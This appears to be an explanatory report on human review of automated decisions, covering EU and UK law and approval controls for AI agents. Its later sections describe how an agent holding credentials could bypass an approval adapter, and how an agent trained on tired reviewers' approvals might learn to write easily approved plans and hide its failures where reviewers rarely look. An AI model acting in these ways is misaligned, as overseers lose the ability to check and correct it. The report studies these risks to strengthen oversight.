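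One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot raised the nose, and the plane stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but whenever a pilot did so, the reading became valid and the warning started again. American headlines focused on the pilots' failure to react correctly, although Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

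In Faas and colleagues' terms, the pilots met the causal condition, but misleading signals weakened their knowledge. Elish objects to treating the pilots' errors as the whole explanation, though she doesn't claim that they did nothing wrong.

The same difficulty arises with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The safety driver was looking down, possibly at a video. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026). She may deserve some of the blame, but a charge against her alone leaves out the people who designed her job, which was to watch a car drive itself and react within seconds.

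Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while operators read on its screen that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. By then investigators had spent months on the case, and the operators had had no way to see the fault. Elish expects people to blame operators mainly just after a highly publicised accident, if the operators could see that something was wrong and the technology worked as designed.

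Nyilasy and colleagues' results are the best experimental support for the idea of a moral crumple zone, because observers assigned more responsibility to the employee when her teammate was an AI. But the scenarios didn't say how much control she had. If she could check and change every decision, a larger share may be fair. She is in a moral crumple zone only if observers overestimate her control. Leib and colleagues' decision-makers had complete control over their choice, so the large share of responsibility they received isn't evidence of misplaced blame. Leib and colleagues also found that observers make some allowance for outside influence.

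Feier and colleagues' results weakly suggest the opposite. Their delegators are more like a manager who decides to use a system than an operator who supervises it. Machines might shield the manager from blame while leaving the operator open to it, which would fit Elish's account, but no experiment here compared the two roles.

The drone experiment shows that people with the least choice don't necessarily accept the blame. A reviewer could feel that she had no real part in a decision while her employer and the public hold her responsible for it. Researchers could study how often this happens by showing observers the same crash, varying how many buttons the overseer had, and telling only some observers the number. If those who know that she had one button blame her less, organisations could protect reviewers by recording which options were active, how long the reviewer had and what a rejection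 would have done.

Such a record might not be enough. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) suggests that people may also assign responsibility based on who could have foreseen the harm. The crew of a self-driving ambulance may have to treat a patient and supervise the driving at the same time. If the ambulance crashed, a log could show that a paramedic had both hands on the patient. Observers might still blame her for agreeing to do both jobs, although her employer could have foreseen the danger just as easily and had more power to prevent it.

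## What the law counts as a human decision: rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

In European and British law, people's rights can depend on whether a human had real influence over a decision or merely took part in it, as the drone overseers with one working button did. If software alone refuses a loan application, the applicant can demand that a person reconsider it, but that specific right does not apply if a bank employee made a real decision. Other rules set out what a reviewer must be able to do.

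### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and asylum cases. The European Commission estimates that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk (cited in Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). The provider (the company that supplies the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended up to July 2026).

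Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to stop it. For example, if a hiring system recommends rejecting an applicant, a recruiter might disregard the recommendation by judging the application without it, override it by offering an interview, or reverse a rejection the system has already sent. The Act doesn't define the three verbs, so other readings are possible.

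Article 14 requires the system to halt "in a safe state" when a reviewer stops it, but does not specify a fallback for when she disregards a recommendation. An organisation could therefore give its reviewers a working reject button but a fallback so bad that they never use the button, though a regulator might object that nobody can oversee such a system effectively.

When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, the organisation using it must also have at least two competent people separately confirm an identification before acting on it. One refusal is therefore enough to prevent action, whereas in Allegheny County a screener who disagrees with the preset choice needs her supervisor's approval. But EU or national law can waive the two-person check, if it considers the check disproportionate, for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match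 can lead to arrest or deportation.

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias falls on the provider, although the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace. A provider can display a warning about over-reliance, but it does not control how long a recruiter has to review each application.

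Enforcement will also be difficult. To show that a reviewer relied too much on a system, a regulator often needs to know what the right decision would have been, but for many decisions nobody knows this. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and to hold both providers and deployers accountable.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the date is now 2 August 2028.

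### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article, reproduced in Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

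Article 22 still applies to an automated decision if a person merely signs it. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority, quotes EU guidelines under which an organisation cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a company that only produced scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The agency described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

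The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans almost every time. The court was also concerned that if only the lender had made a decision, the applicant would have rights against the lender, which couldn't explain the score, but no Article 22 rights against the company that produced the score and could explain it.

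A bank employee may therefore believe that she decides each loan when, in law, the credit agency has already made an automated decision. It is unclear how heavily she must rely on the score for this to happen. If she refuses 98% of people with low scores without reading their files, the judgment almost certainly applies. If she reads every file and still refuses 98%, the refusal rate alone can't show whether the score determined the results or she reached the same conclusions herself.

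Regulators are paying more attention to Article 22. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links it to an €825 million fine for Uber. According to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, has chosen automated recruitment decisions for its joint enforcement in 2027.

### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

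The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A–22D on 5 February 2026. The UK version, still titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person from their data. The articles don't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations specifying whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case.

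British organisations now have more freedom to automate than those in the EU. They can generally let software make significant decisions, provided they tell the people affected about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

These safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions. They do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). An organisation can therefore avoid them by giving a person a meaningful role, but it also has a reason to exaggerate that role.

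The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted criteria for telling human decisions from solely automated ones. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should take the relevant facts into account, understand the system's logic and limits, and have the authority to change the decision before it takes effect. Every decision must be reviewed this way. If a manager reads five of 100 automated rejections, the other 95 are still solely automated. People who designed the system or typed in the data don't count as reviewers. Organisations should also record how a human was involved.

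The draft also excludes systems that only apply a rule a person has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. A British insurer with a system like Cigna's PxDx, which checks bills against a list that the company's staff wrote, could argue that people made the decision when they wrote the list. A patient could reply that refusing to pay for treatment requires an evaluation of his own case. The draft also lists denial of insurance among the effects that can make a decision significant.

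Many employers seem to fail the ICO's test without realising it. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of an ICO report on recruitment, reports that most of the employers the ICO dealt with believed their software only supported decisions, but that hiring managers often concentrated on applicants with high scores. In one case study, a manager reads the applications marked "green" and glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. Two applicants for the same job can therefore have different legal rights.

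The criteria may still change. The ICO consulted on the draft until 29 May 2026, and in November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expected by the end of the year.

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for a tougher standard, including a dedicated AI law and a new regulator, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. The committee argues that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. The recommendations have no legal force unless the government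 and Parliament act on them.

*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) discusses the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human is not enough. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a judgement that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that judgement in the time available.

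Independence of this kind would be hard to prove. Recording a reviewer's opinion before she sees the recommendation would show only that her first view was independent. The recommendation could still change her final decision, as in the heart-sound experiment, where some doctors abandoned correct first answers.

### The Tameside duty to inquire

British public authorities have a further duty that applies whether or not a decision counts as automated. It comes from a 1970s dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with schools open to all. After an election, the new council decided to keep them. That left little time to select pupils for the next school year, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out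 the original plan.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled against the minister. One of the judges, Lord Diplock, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

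Later cases settled how demanding the duty is. Huq explains that, under a 2014 judgment about the remains of King Richard III, the decision about how far to investigate is mainly the authority's. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. In 2019 the Court of Appeal reaffirmed that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is that it has the relevant information.

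How this applies to AI is still disputed. Huq thinks that when a recommendation materially influences a decision, the authority should also inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable. Suppose a council officer uses a tool to decide which homeless families need urgent housing, but its developers tested it only on single adults. She may know the family's circumstances well and still not know whether the recommendation is reliable. If she relies heavily on it, that lack of knowledge could make her decision irrational. She needs to know much less about the tool if she uses it only to choose which file to open first.

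The law firm Browne Jacobson takes a similar view of council decisions, warning that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where key inputs came from or how good they were. Huq reports that the legal scholar Paul Craig goes further and thinks courts should examine decisions more closely when AI threatens fundamental rights.

Huq and Craig would probably disagree about whether an authority had inquired enough if it read the supplier's accuracy figures without testing them. A court applying the existing standard would uphold the decision if a reasonable authority could have been satisfied with those figures, whereas Craig's approach would allow the court to expect independent tests. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a recent case suggesting that the duty is already stricter for some decisions to detain migrants. This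 gives Craig some indirect support, because it suggests that courts may demand more when someone's liberty is at stake.

### Applying the rules to three reviewers

Suppose a public agency's software recommends a weekly disability payment of £80 for a claimant who should get £120. The table compares three officers who might review the recommendation. The assessments are inferences from the rules, since a court would look at the details of each case.

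| Officer | AI Act, once it applies | Is the decision solely automated? | UK duty to inquire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything unread | The provider may have complied, but the agency may not have | Almost certainly | At risk if nobody checked the important facts |
| Reads the file but can only reject | Unclear if "disregard, override or reverse" requires a power to substitute | Unclear, because she can't set the amount | Met if she had the information she needed |
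| Reads the file and can override with reasons | Probably complies | Probably not | Met on the same condition, and her reasons help to prove it |

A long run of approvals is reason to suspect that an officer isn't reviewing the cases, although the software may have been right each time. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases and a careful officer would notice half of those errors, she would reject about one case in 40, and the chance of her approving 200 in a row would be less than 1%. If an officer signs decisions without reading the files, the decisions are solely automated, and in the UK claimants are entitled to the safeguards.

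The officer who can reject the software's figure but not change it is the hardest to classify. She would fully control the outcome if the only choice were whether to pay the benefit, but here the amount also matters. If a rejection stops all payment until the software produces a new figure, she may approve £80 although she believes £120 is correct. She has influenced the outcome because she could have blocked it, but in its draft, the ICO also expects "discretion and authority to alter the decision". An agency would be safer if she could send the case to someone who can set the amount.

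The officer who can override the recommendation will usually satisfy the rules if she has enough time and training. Her review helps the claimant only if the officer notices the mistake. If she reads the file carefully and still approves £80, the claimant doesn't have the specific rights that come with an automated decision and must use an ordinary appeal or other legal routes.

### Ben Green's criticism

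The ICO's test covers how the reviewer takes part in a decision, but not whether she improves it. The EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. The bail judges who did worse than their algorithm would not meet the EDPS definition, but they might well pass a test like the ICO's, because they read a report on each defendant and were free to override the algorithm.

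Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that this problem is widespread. Green examined 41 laws, proposed laws and official documents from around the world, including material on Allegheny County's screening tool. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 does. Green concludes that human oversight policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, but that most research suggests they can't do so reliably.

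This leads to a second flaw, because requiring oversight that doesn't work makes a faulty system look acceptable without fixing it. When the system causes harm, the agency and the supplier can point out that an official made the final decision. Similar reasoning helped the Alabama developer escape liability, because its licence left final decisions to doctors. In Green's view, such policies let agencies and suppliers shift accountability onto junior staff.

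Green proposes two-stage "institutional oversight" rather than banning algorithms or letting them decide alone. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why it is appropriate, with evidence that it improves decisions and that the planned human oversight works. The agency would then publish the justification and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. Adding a reviewer would not make a system acceptable if it violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy.

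The evidence on reviewers is more mixed than Green's summary suggests. Allegheny County's staff caught many cases where a fault had lowered the score, and about a tenth of the bail judges outperformed the algorithm. But success in one office doesn't show that oversight will work in another, so these differences strengthen the case for asking each agency for its own evidence.

Public approval is a weaker safeguard if the agency controls the alternative. An agency that has let its waiting list grow to a year could offer the public a choice between a mediocre algorithm and another year of delays. People might approve the algorithm because the alternative is worse, which is also why Oregon's voters approved large school budgets. A better process would let the public choose among several options, such as hiring more staff.

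### What else a human reviewer might be for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, agree that lawmakers often add people to automated systems carelessly. Policymakers add a person to supply something an algorithm lacks, such as flexibility, but the combination can create new problems. In the heart-sound experiment, for example, doctors lost confidence in their own answers because a failing AI disagreed with them. The paper calls this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

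Their account is also a partial reply to Green, because correcting errors is only one of the nine roles they identify. The last column of the table is an inference about what each role requires.

| Role | What the person is there to do | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, bias and unusual cases | Relevant information and an override |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency | A stop control and regular practice |
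| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | An understanding of how it was reached |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected as an individual | Time to listen |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Enough control to make blame fair |
| Stand-in | Show that a human took part | Little more than her presence |
| Friction | Slow the process down | The power to delay |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human in the job | Only the job itself |
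| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Knowledge of how it works |

A bail judge who predicts misconduct less accurately than the algorithm may still be worth keeping, because she can listen to a defendant and explain why he must stay in jail. A benefits officer who can only reject a recommendation can slow the process down but can't correct the amount. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who is there mainly to take the blame and has too little control to prevent harm.

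Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to state which role a person is supposed to play and to regulate the person and machine as one system. They point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as examples. If an agency said its officers were there to catch errors, a regulator could include some wrong recommendations in test cases and count how many the officers caught. If the agency said the officers were there to give claimants a hearing, the regulator could check how long they spent with each claimant and whether they could act on what they heard.

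This approach is compatible with much of Green's proposal. But Green would keep an algorithm out of use until the evidence existed, while Crootof and colleagues take no general position on whether a human or an algorithm should decide. Naming a different role for the human also doesn't excuse a system that is often wrong. Even if an officer listens carefully, a claimant who is entitled to £120 a week and gets £80 has lost £40 a week.

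## Approve, edit and reject in AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of actions and carries them out with tools such as a web browser, a company database or a payment service. A benefits officer reviews one recommendation per claimant, but someone supervising an agent may get dozens of approval requests during one task. Some products let the supervisor approve, edit or reject each action. An edit is an override because the supervisor replaces the agent's action with her own.

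### A payment waiting for approval

Suppose an agent in a company's accounts department reads an invoice and proposes to pay a supplier £4,800. The language model only writes a "tool call", a request that specifies the payment tool, amount and account number. Ordinary software then runs the tool, so developers can put a review between the request and the payment.

LangChain makes a toolkit for building agents. Under LangChain's *human in the loop*, developers choose which tools need a review, and tools set to auto-approve run at once. They also choose which responses the reviewer has. One example in LangChain's reference pages lets her approve or edit the writing of a file, but not reject it. If the payment tool allows all three, her choices have these effects:

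| Reviewer's response | Payment | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Goes ahead unchanged | Continues the task |
| Edit | Goes ahead in the reviewer's version | Continues, with a note that a reviewer replaced the request |
| Reject | Doesn't go ahead | Receives any feedback and continues, so it may propose another payment |
| No answer | Doesn't go ahead | Stays paused, with its progress saved |

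A rejection therefore doesn't end the task. The toolkit's directory entry on skills.sh, *langchain-middleware*, likewise describes execution continuing after a reviewer rejects an action with feedback. If she writes "wrong account number", the agent can correct the request, but if she gives no reason, it may ask for much the same payment again, as Oregon's school boards did.

Edits can also cause repeated requests. rudaks (2025), a Korean blog that translates LangChain's documentation, warns that a large edit may make the model re-evaluate its approach and run the tool several times. Suppose the reviewer cuts the payment to £2,400 because only half the goods arrived. The agent might treat the other £2,400 as still owed and propose paying that too. The second request would also go to the reviewer, but a colleague who didn't know about the missing goods might find it reasonable.

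If nobody answers, the agent keeps waiting for consent, so a correct payment may be late and incur a fee. A developer who adds a deadline also has to decide what the agent does if nobody responds by then.

Other developers offer simpler versions. In an example from CloudWeGo's *Eino Human-in-the-Loop Framework*, the documentation for another toolkit, the user can approve or reject a ticket booking before the agent makes it. In an example from ArcGIS, a mapping product, the request shows the tool's name and inputs, followed by "Do you approve?" A reviewer can see from those inputs exactly what the tool will do, but for a payment, she couldn't tell from an amount and an account number whether the supplier had delivered anything.

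Agreeing also takes the least work. In LangChain's example code, an approval is one word, while a rejection includes a message and an edit contains a complete replacement action. Similarly, Allegheny County's supervisors had to justify a decision only when they disagreed with the high-risk preset.

### Tying an approval to one payment

An approval can be applied to the wrong action. By default, LangChain groups the review requests from one step of the agent's work and matches the reviewer's answers to them by order. If an application displayed three payments in a different order, the reviewer's approval of one could release another. Developers can avoid this with a setting that gives each request its own identifier.

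*Guarded Commits* proposes a much stricter link. Its starting point is that a log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify what Alice approved or under which rules. The agent may also hold the password that authorises the action, in which case it can act without her approval. Under the proposed design, only a separate program called the commit adapter holds that password. The adapter acts only if four conditions are met. The paper's main example is a change to a company's code, but the same conditions would apply to a payment like this:

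| Condition | What the adapter checks | Example of a payment it would block |
|---|---|---|
| The required review took place | The agent's actual steps included the right kind of review | A foreign payment that a clerk approved when the rules require the finance director |
| The rules and records match | The decision used the rules and past records fixed at the start of the transaction | A payment approved under last month's spending limits |
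| The action is identical | The payment matches the approved version exactly | A payment whose account number changed after approval |
| Any shortcut is valid | A reused or automatic decision passed the tests set for it | A payment that relies on an old approval from someone whose authority has lapsed |

The adapter compares payments by their hashes, short codes that change if any detail changes. When a reviewer edits a payment, the record contains hashes of the original payment, the change and the edited payment, and only the edited payment can go ahead. Each approval can be used only once per transaction. If the payment service fails, the adapter can retry with an identifier that marks the request as a repeat, but this prevents a double payment only if the service recognises the identifier.

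The approval and its evidence go into a ledger that software can add to but not rewrite. The ledger includes the information shown to the reviewer, her identity and credentials, the version of the rules and the time. An investigator could tell from it what was on her screen, but not whether she read it or what a supplier told her by phone. *Guarded Commits* acknowledges that a valid approval may still be a wrong decision.

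The design fails if the agent can get the password, because it could then bypass the adapter however carefully the reviewer checked its requests. According to the paper, coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands in an environment where they can access the user's credentials.

Nobody has yet tested the design in live use. The researchers ran the check for missing reviews on 999 artificial workflows, and it accepted every sound one and rejected every faulty one. They tested the checks on reviewers' authority with invented credentials. These tests show that the logic works on the faults the researchers inserted, but they don't show that it would stop an agent or attacker trying to get around it.

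### Learning from past decisions

*Guarded Commits* also describes ways to ask people for decisions less often. Software can reuse an earlier decision if the rules and all the relevant details match and the original reviewer's authority is still valid. When it does, it must write a new record that can be traced to the original decision.

Exact matching is cautious, but it works only if the organisation chooses the right details to match. Two invoices with the same supplier, amount and account number could be two months' rent or one bill sent twice. Reusing the first approval would be safe only if the software also compared distinguishing details, such as the invoice number and the month.

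Corrections can also reduce later work. A second log records how the approved versions differ from the agent's proposals. If reviewers keep correcting the same accounting code, the company can add an automatic check for it. A rule that approves payments without human review has to meet a higher standard. Even if reviewers have long agreed with the agent, the company must state which cases the rule covers, what its checks might miss and how to undo its effects.

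The researchers simulated these shortcuts on 271,035 records of earlier human decisions, and nobody used the new system. The last column shows how often a shortcut's result would have differed from the recorded decision.

| Type of decision | Records | Reviews skipped by reuse alone | Reviews skipped by reuse and rules | Disagreement among skipped reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to code | 33,056 | 0.9% | 8.5% | About 1% |
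| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 25.0% | About 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 72.0% (no rule used) | About 38% |

The translation rule approved short, supposedly low-risk passages that had passed automatic checks. People had changed about 63% of the extra passages it let through. Some changes only made the wording smoother, and a different translation isn't necessarily better. Still, reviewers often did something the checks didn't cover. Reuse alone also gave a different translation from the human one in about a third of the cases where it skipped review, even though the source text was identical.

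The rule for code did better, perhaps because it was narrower, approving only changes to documentation. With reuse, it would have skipped about 2,800 reviews, of which roughly 28 would have ended differently. According to the paper, the number of disagreements doesn't show how much harm they would do, so a company would want to read those 28 before adopting the rule.

### Recording the agent's diagnosis

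*RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes an agent at the Chinese technology company Tencent that helps staff build and run software for recommending products to customers. When the training of a new model fails, the agent reads the error logs, writes a diagnosis and suggests new settings. The system records the diagnosis and the suggested settings before an operator decides what to do.

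If the operator approves the suggested settings, training starts again with them. If she rejects them, the run ends, unlike in LangChain, and the system records the failure. She can also override the agent by uploading her own settings, although the system uses the word "overrides" for the agent's suggestions. When the agent reports confidence below 0.4, the system disables the approve button and the operator has to write her own settings.

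Recording the agent's diagnosis makes it easier to judge an approval fairly. An operator who followed a plausible but false diagnosis is less at fault than one who approved settings that contradicted the diagnosis. However, the record doesn't show what an operator would have concluded from the logs alone. She reads the agent's explanation first, so it may shape how she sees the problem.

Ao and colleagues give three reasons for keeping a person involved. Some of the agent's diagnoses made sense in isolation but conflicted with business rules it had no information about. Operators also based decisions on things nobody had written down, such as an upcoming sales campaign. Finally, the company wants to be able to trace a later failure to a specific approval. Tracing failures this way makes the operator easy to identify, so the saved diagnosis is important protection for her.

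There is very little evidence from people. In an eight-day pilot in March 2026, two test accounts made 16 runs. Nine finished, and one was still waiting for an answer when the pilot ended. Ao and colleagues had not yet measured how often operators approve suggestions or how accurate the diagnoses are. Their impression, which they present as a hypothesis, was that campaign managers treated a suggestion as authoritative while engineers treated it as something to edit.

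### Experts who followed the agent's lead

In a review step, a person sees the agent's finished proposal, but the agent may already have influenced the choices behind it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (27 October 2026) reports a randomised trial of this influence. In the trial, 50 professional analysts worked with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, on data about a fictional farming cooperative and had to recommend whether to expand or end a programme that advised farmers.

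The analysis required four choices on which competent people could disagree. For example, analysts could measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs, as Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment*. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly for that option, and participants didn't know the agent had been assigned a side.

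In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, participants chose the agent's option about 86% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. The paper reports the effect as 72 percentage points, the difference between how often participants chose an option when the agent favoured it (about 86%) and when it favoured the alternative (14%). Asked to justify their choices, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and just over half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

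Both options were defensible, so these results don't show that the analysts made mistakes. They were also still paying attention, since most could accurately recall what they had chosen. Some may have found the agent's arguments convincing. But someone reading their explanations would have had little idea that a coin flip had influenced most of the analysis.

The agent's side on the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the coin flips for the analytical choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance. If the finding holds up, a manager who reviews only the final recommendation may be approving the result of choices she never saw.

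KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, gives more detail from the paper. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even when participants already had a view, they switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed, much as some doctors did in the heart-sound experiment.

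The trial probably exaggerates the influence of an ordinary agent, because the researchers told this one to take sides. It also used only one task, with artificial data and a subject unfamiliar to the participants, nearly a third of whom had at most two years' experience in analysis. On the other hand, an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. If many analysts used that agent, its repeated choices could make their reports agree, and readers could mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

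### How supervising an agent can wear people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it. A user has to pursue her own goal while checking a long stream of plans, tool calls and results that the agent produces faster than she can read. After approving many harmless requests, she stops paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. She also gets less practice at the work itself, so she is less able to recognise a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar "irony of automation" in 1983, in which automation erodes the skills that operators need when it fails.

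In its most distinctive claim, the paper argues that if developers treat approvals as evidence of good work when training an agent, the agent also learns from the approvals of tired reviewers. It may then learn to write confident, simplified plans that are easy to approve. Reviewers are less likely to check such plans carefully, so more of their approvals become unreliable. If an agent could predict what reviewers rarely inspect, it might even confine its failures to those areas.

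Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and haven't measured it. They draw on studies of automation, chatbots and programmers, and on users' own accounts. They don't report how often people approve agents' requests, and a high approval rate would not by itself show fatigue, because most requests may be harmless. They suggest watching for changes instead. If review times fall while approvals stay constant, or if complicated requests take no longer to review than simple ones, reviewers may have stopped examining the requests.

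Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results, because a search engine returns a document to evaluate, while an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a plan. They accept that better tools would help, but not with fatigue after hours of approvals or with reviewers who lack the right expertise. They also question whether better-trained agents will make oversight unnecessary, since training on the preferences of tired users could reinforce the problem.

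Agents can also help reviewers use their attention well. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that sorts suspicious emails and explains its verdicts. Security analysts who used it identified up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Both the sorting and the explanations contributed to the gain in efficiency. Bono works for Microsoft, and the results cover only performance with the agent's help. They don't show how well analysts would do without it after a year, which is what Mitchell and colleagues worry about.

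Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies. Reviewers could write down their own view first, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before an important approval. The agent could present a sensible unit of work once it is finished, so that a reviewer sees related actions together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI and avoid giving approval powers to someone who benefits from quick approval. The paper doesn't test these measures on people supervising agents.

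A company can measure reviewers' attention more directly by planting known errors, or "canaries". If a reviewer catches 24 of 40 planted errors, her true detection rate is probably between 45% and 75%. The company would have to make sure that no fake payment went out when she missed one. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to punish people rather than give them breaks.

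### Fewer requests, written rules, samples and reasons

Asking a reviewer to approve fewer of an agent's actions can help her catch more mistakes, provided the actions she still sees include enough of the wrong ones. Suppose an agent proposes 200 payments a week, four of them wrong, and she has 100 minutes to review them. At 30 seconds each, she might catch 30% of the errors, or 1.2 a week on average. If the system asks her about only 40 or so payments, she has about two and a half minutes for each and might catch 80% of the errors among them. That would average 2.4 a week if the 40 included three of the wrong payments, but only 0.8 if they included one.

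In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) tested 16 language models as shopping agents in simulated purchases. Fifteen people acted as shoppers and decided whether an agent should buy a product, ask first or leave it. The models often bought products when information about something important to the shopper, such as the fit of a shoe, was missing or contradictory. In 60% of those cases, the model had noted the problem.

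The researchers then had a separate, cheaper model check the evidence before each purchase and ask for confirmation if it was inadequate. With the most permissive instructions, the model asked 181 times, compared with 657 if the agents had asked before every purchase. It stopped every purchase with inadequate evidence. But the researchers had removed or contradicted the evidence in those cases, which probably made the problem easier to detect than on a real shopping site. The check also didn't cover other reasons to ask, such as a product that the shopper couldn't return.

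Written rules save more time, but an agent may not follow them. Shimizu and colleagues gave each model a short list of rules based on one participant's choices, such as asking first if a purchase was non-returnable. Without the list, models bought in 39–87% of the cases where that person had not allowed an automatic purchase. With it, the range fell to 11–48%, but the share of permitted purchases that the models failed to make rose from 15% to 36%. The researchers tested the models on the same cases they had used to create the lists, so these figures measure how well the models followed the rules, not how well the rules would suit new cases.

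Simple limits worked much better. When a product cost 20% more than the shopper's stated maximum, the models bought it only 0.4% of the time. A company could reasonably expect an agent to follow "never spend over £500" more reliably than "ask me if the evidence looks weak", but it should still enforce the limit outside the agent. Even external enforcement may be incomplete. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a separate layer of rules between an agent and a simulated robot stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions.

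People also want different rules. Even when a product suited the shopper, had good evidence behind it and could be returned, people withheld permission to buy it automatically in 37 of 63 judgements. A statistical model trained on 30–40 of one person's choices typically predicted correctly about 79% of the time whether that person would allow an automatic purchase. Rules that users write themselves may not be a good substitute for approving each action. Shimizu and colleagues cite a study by Yan in which such rules did worse.

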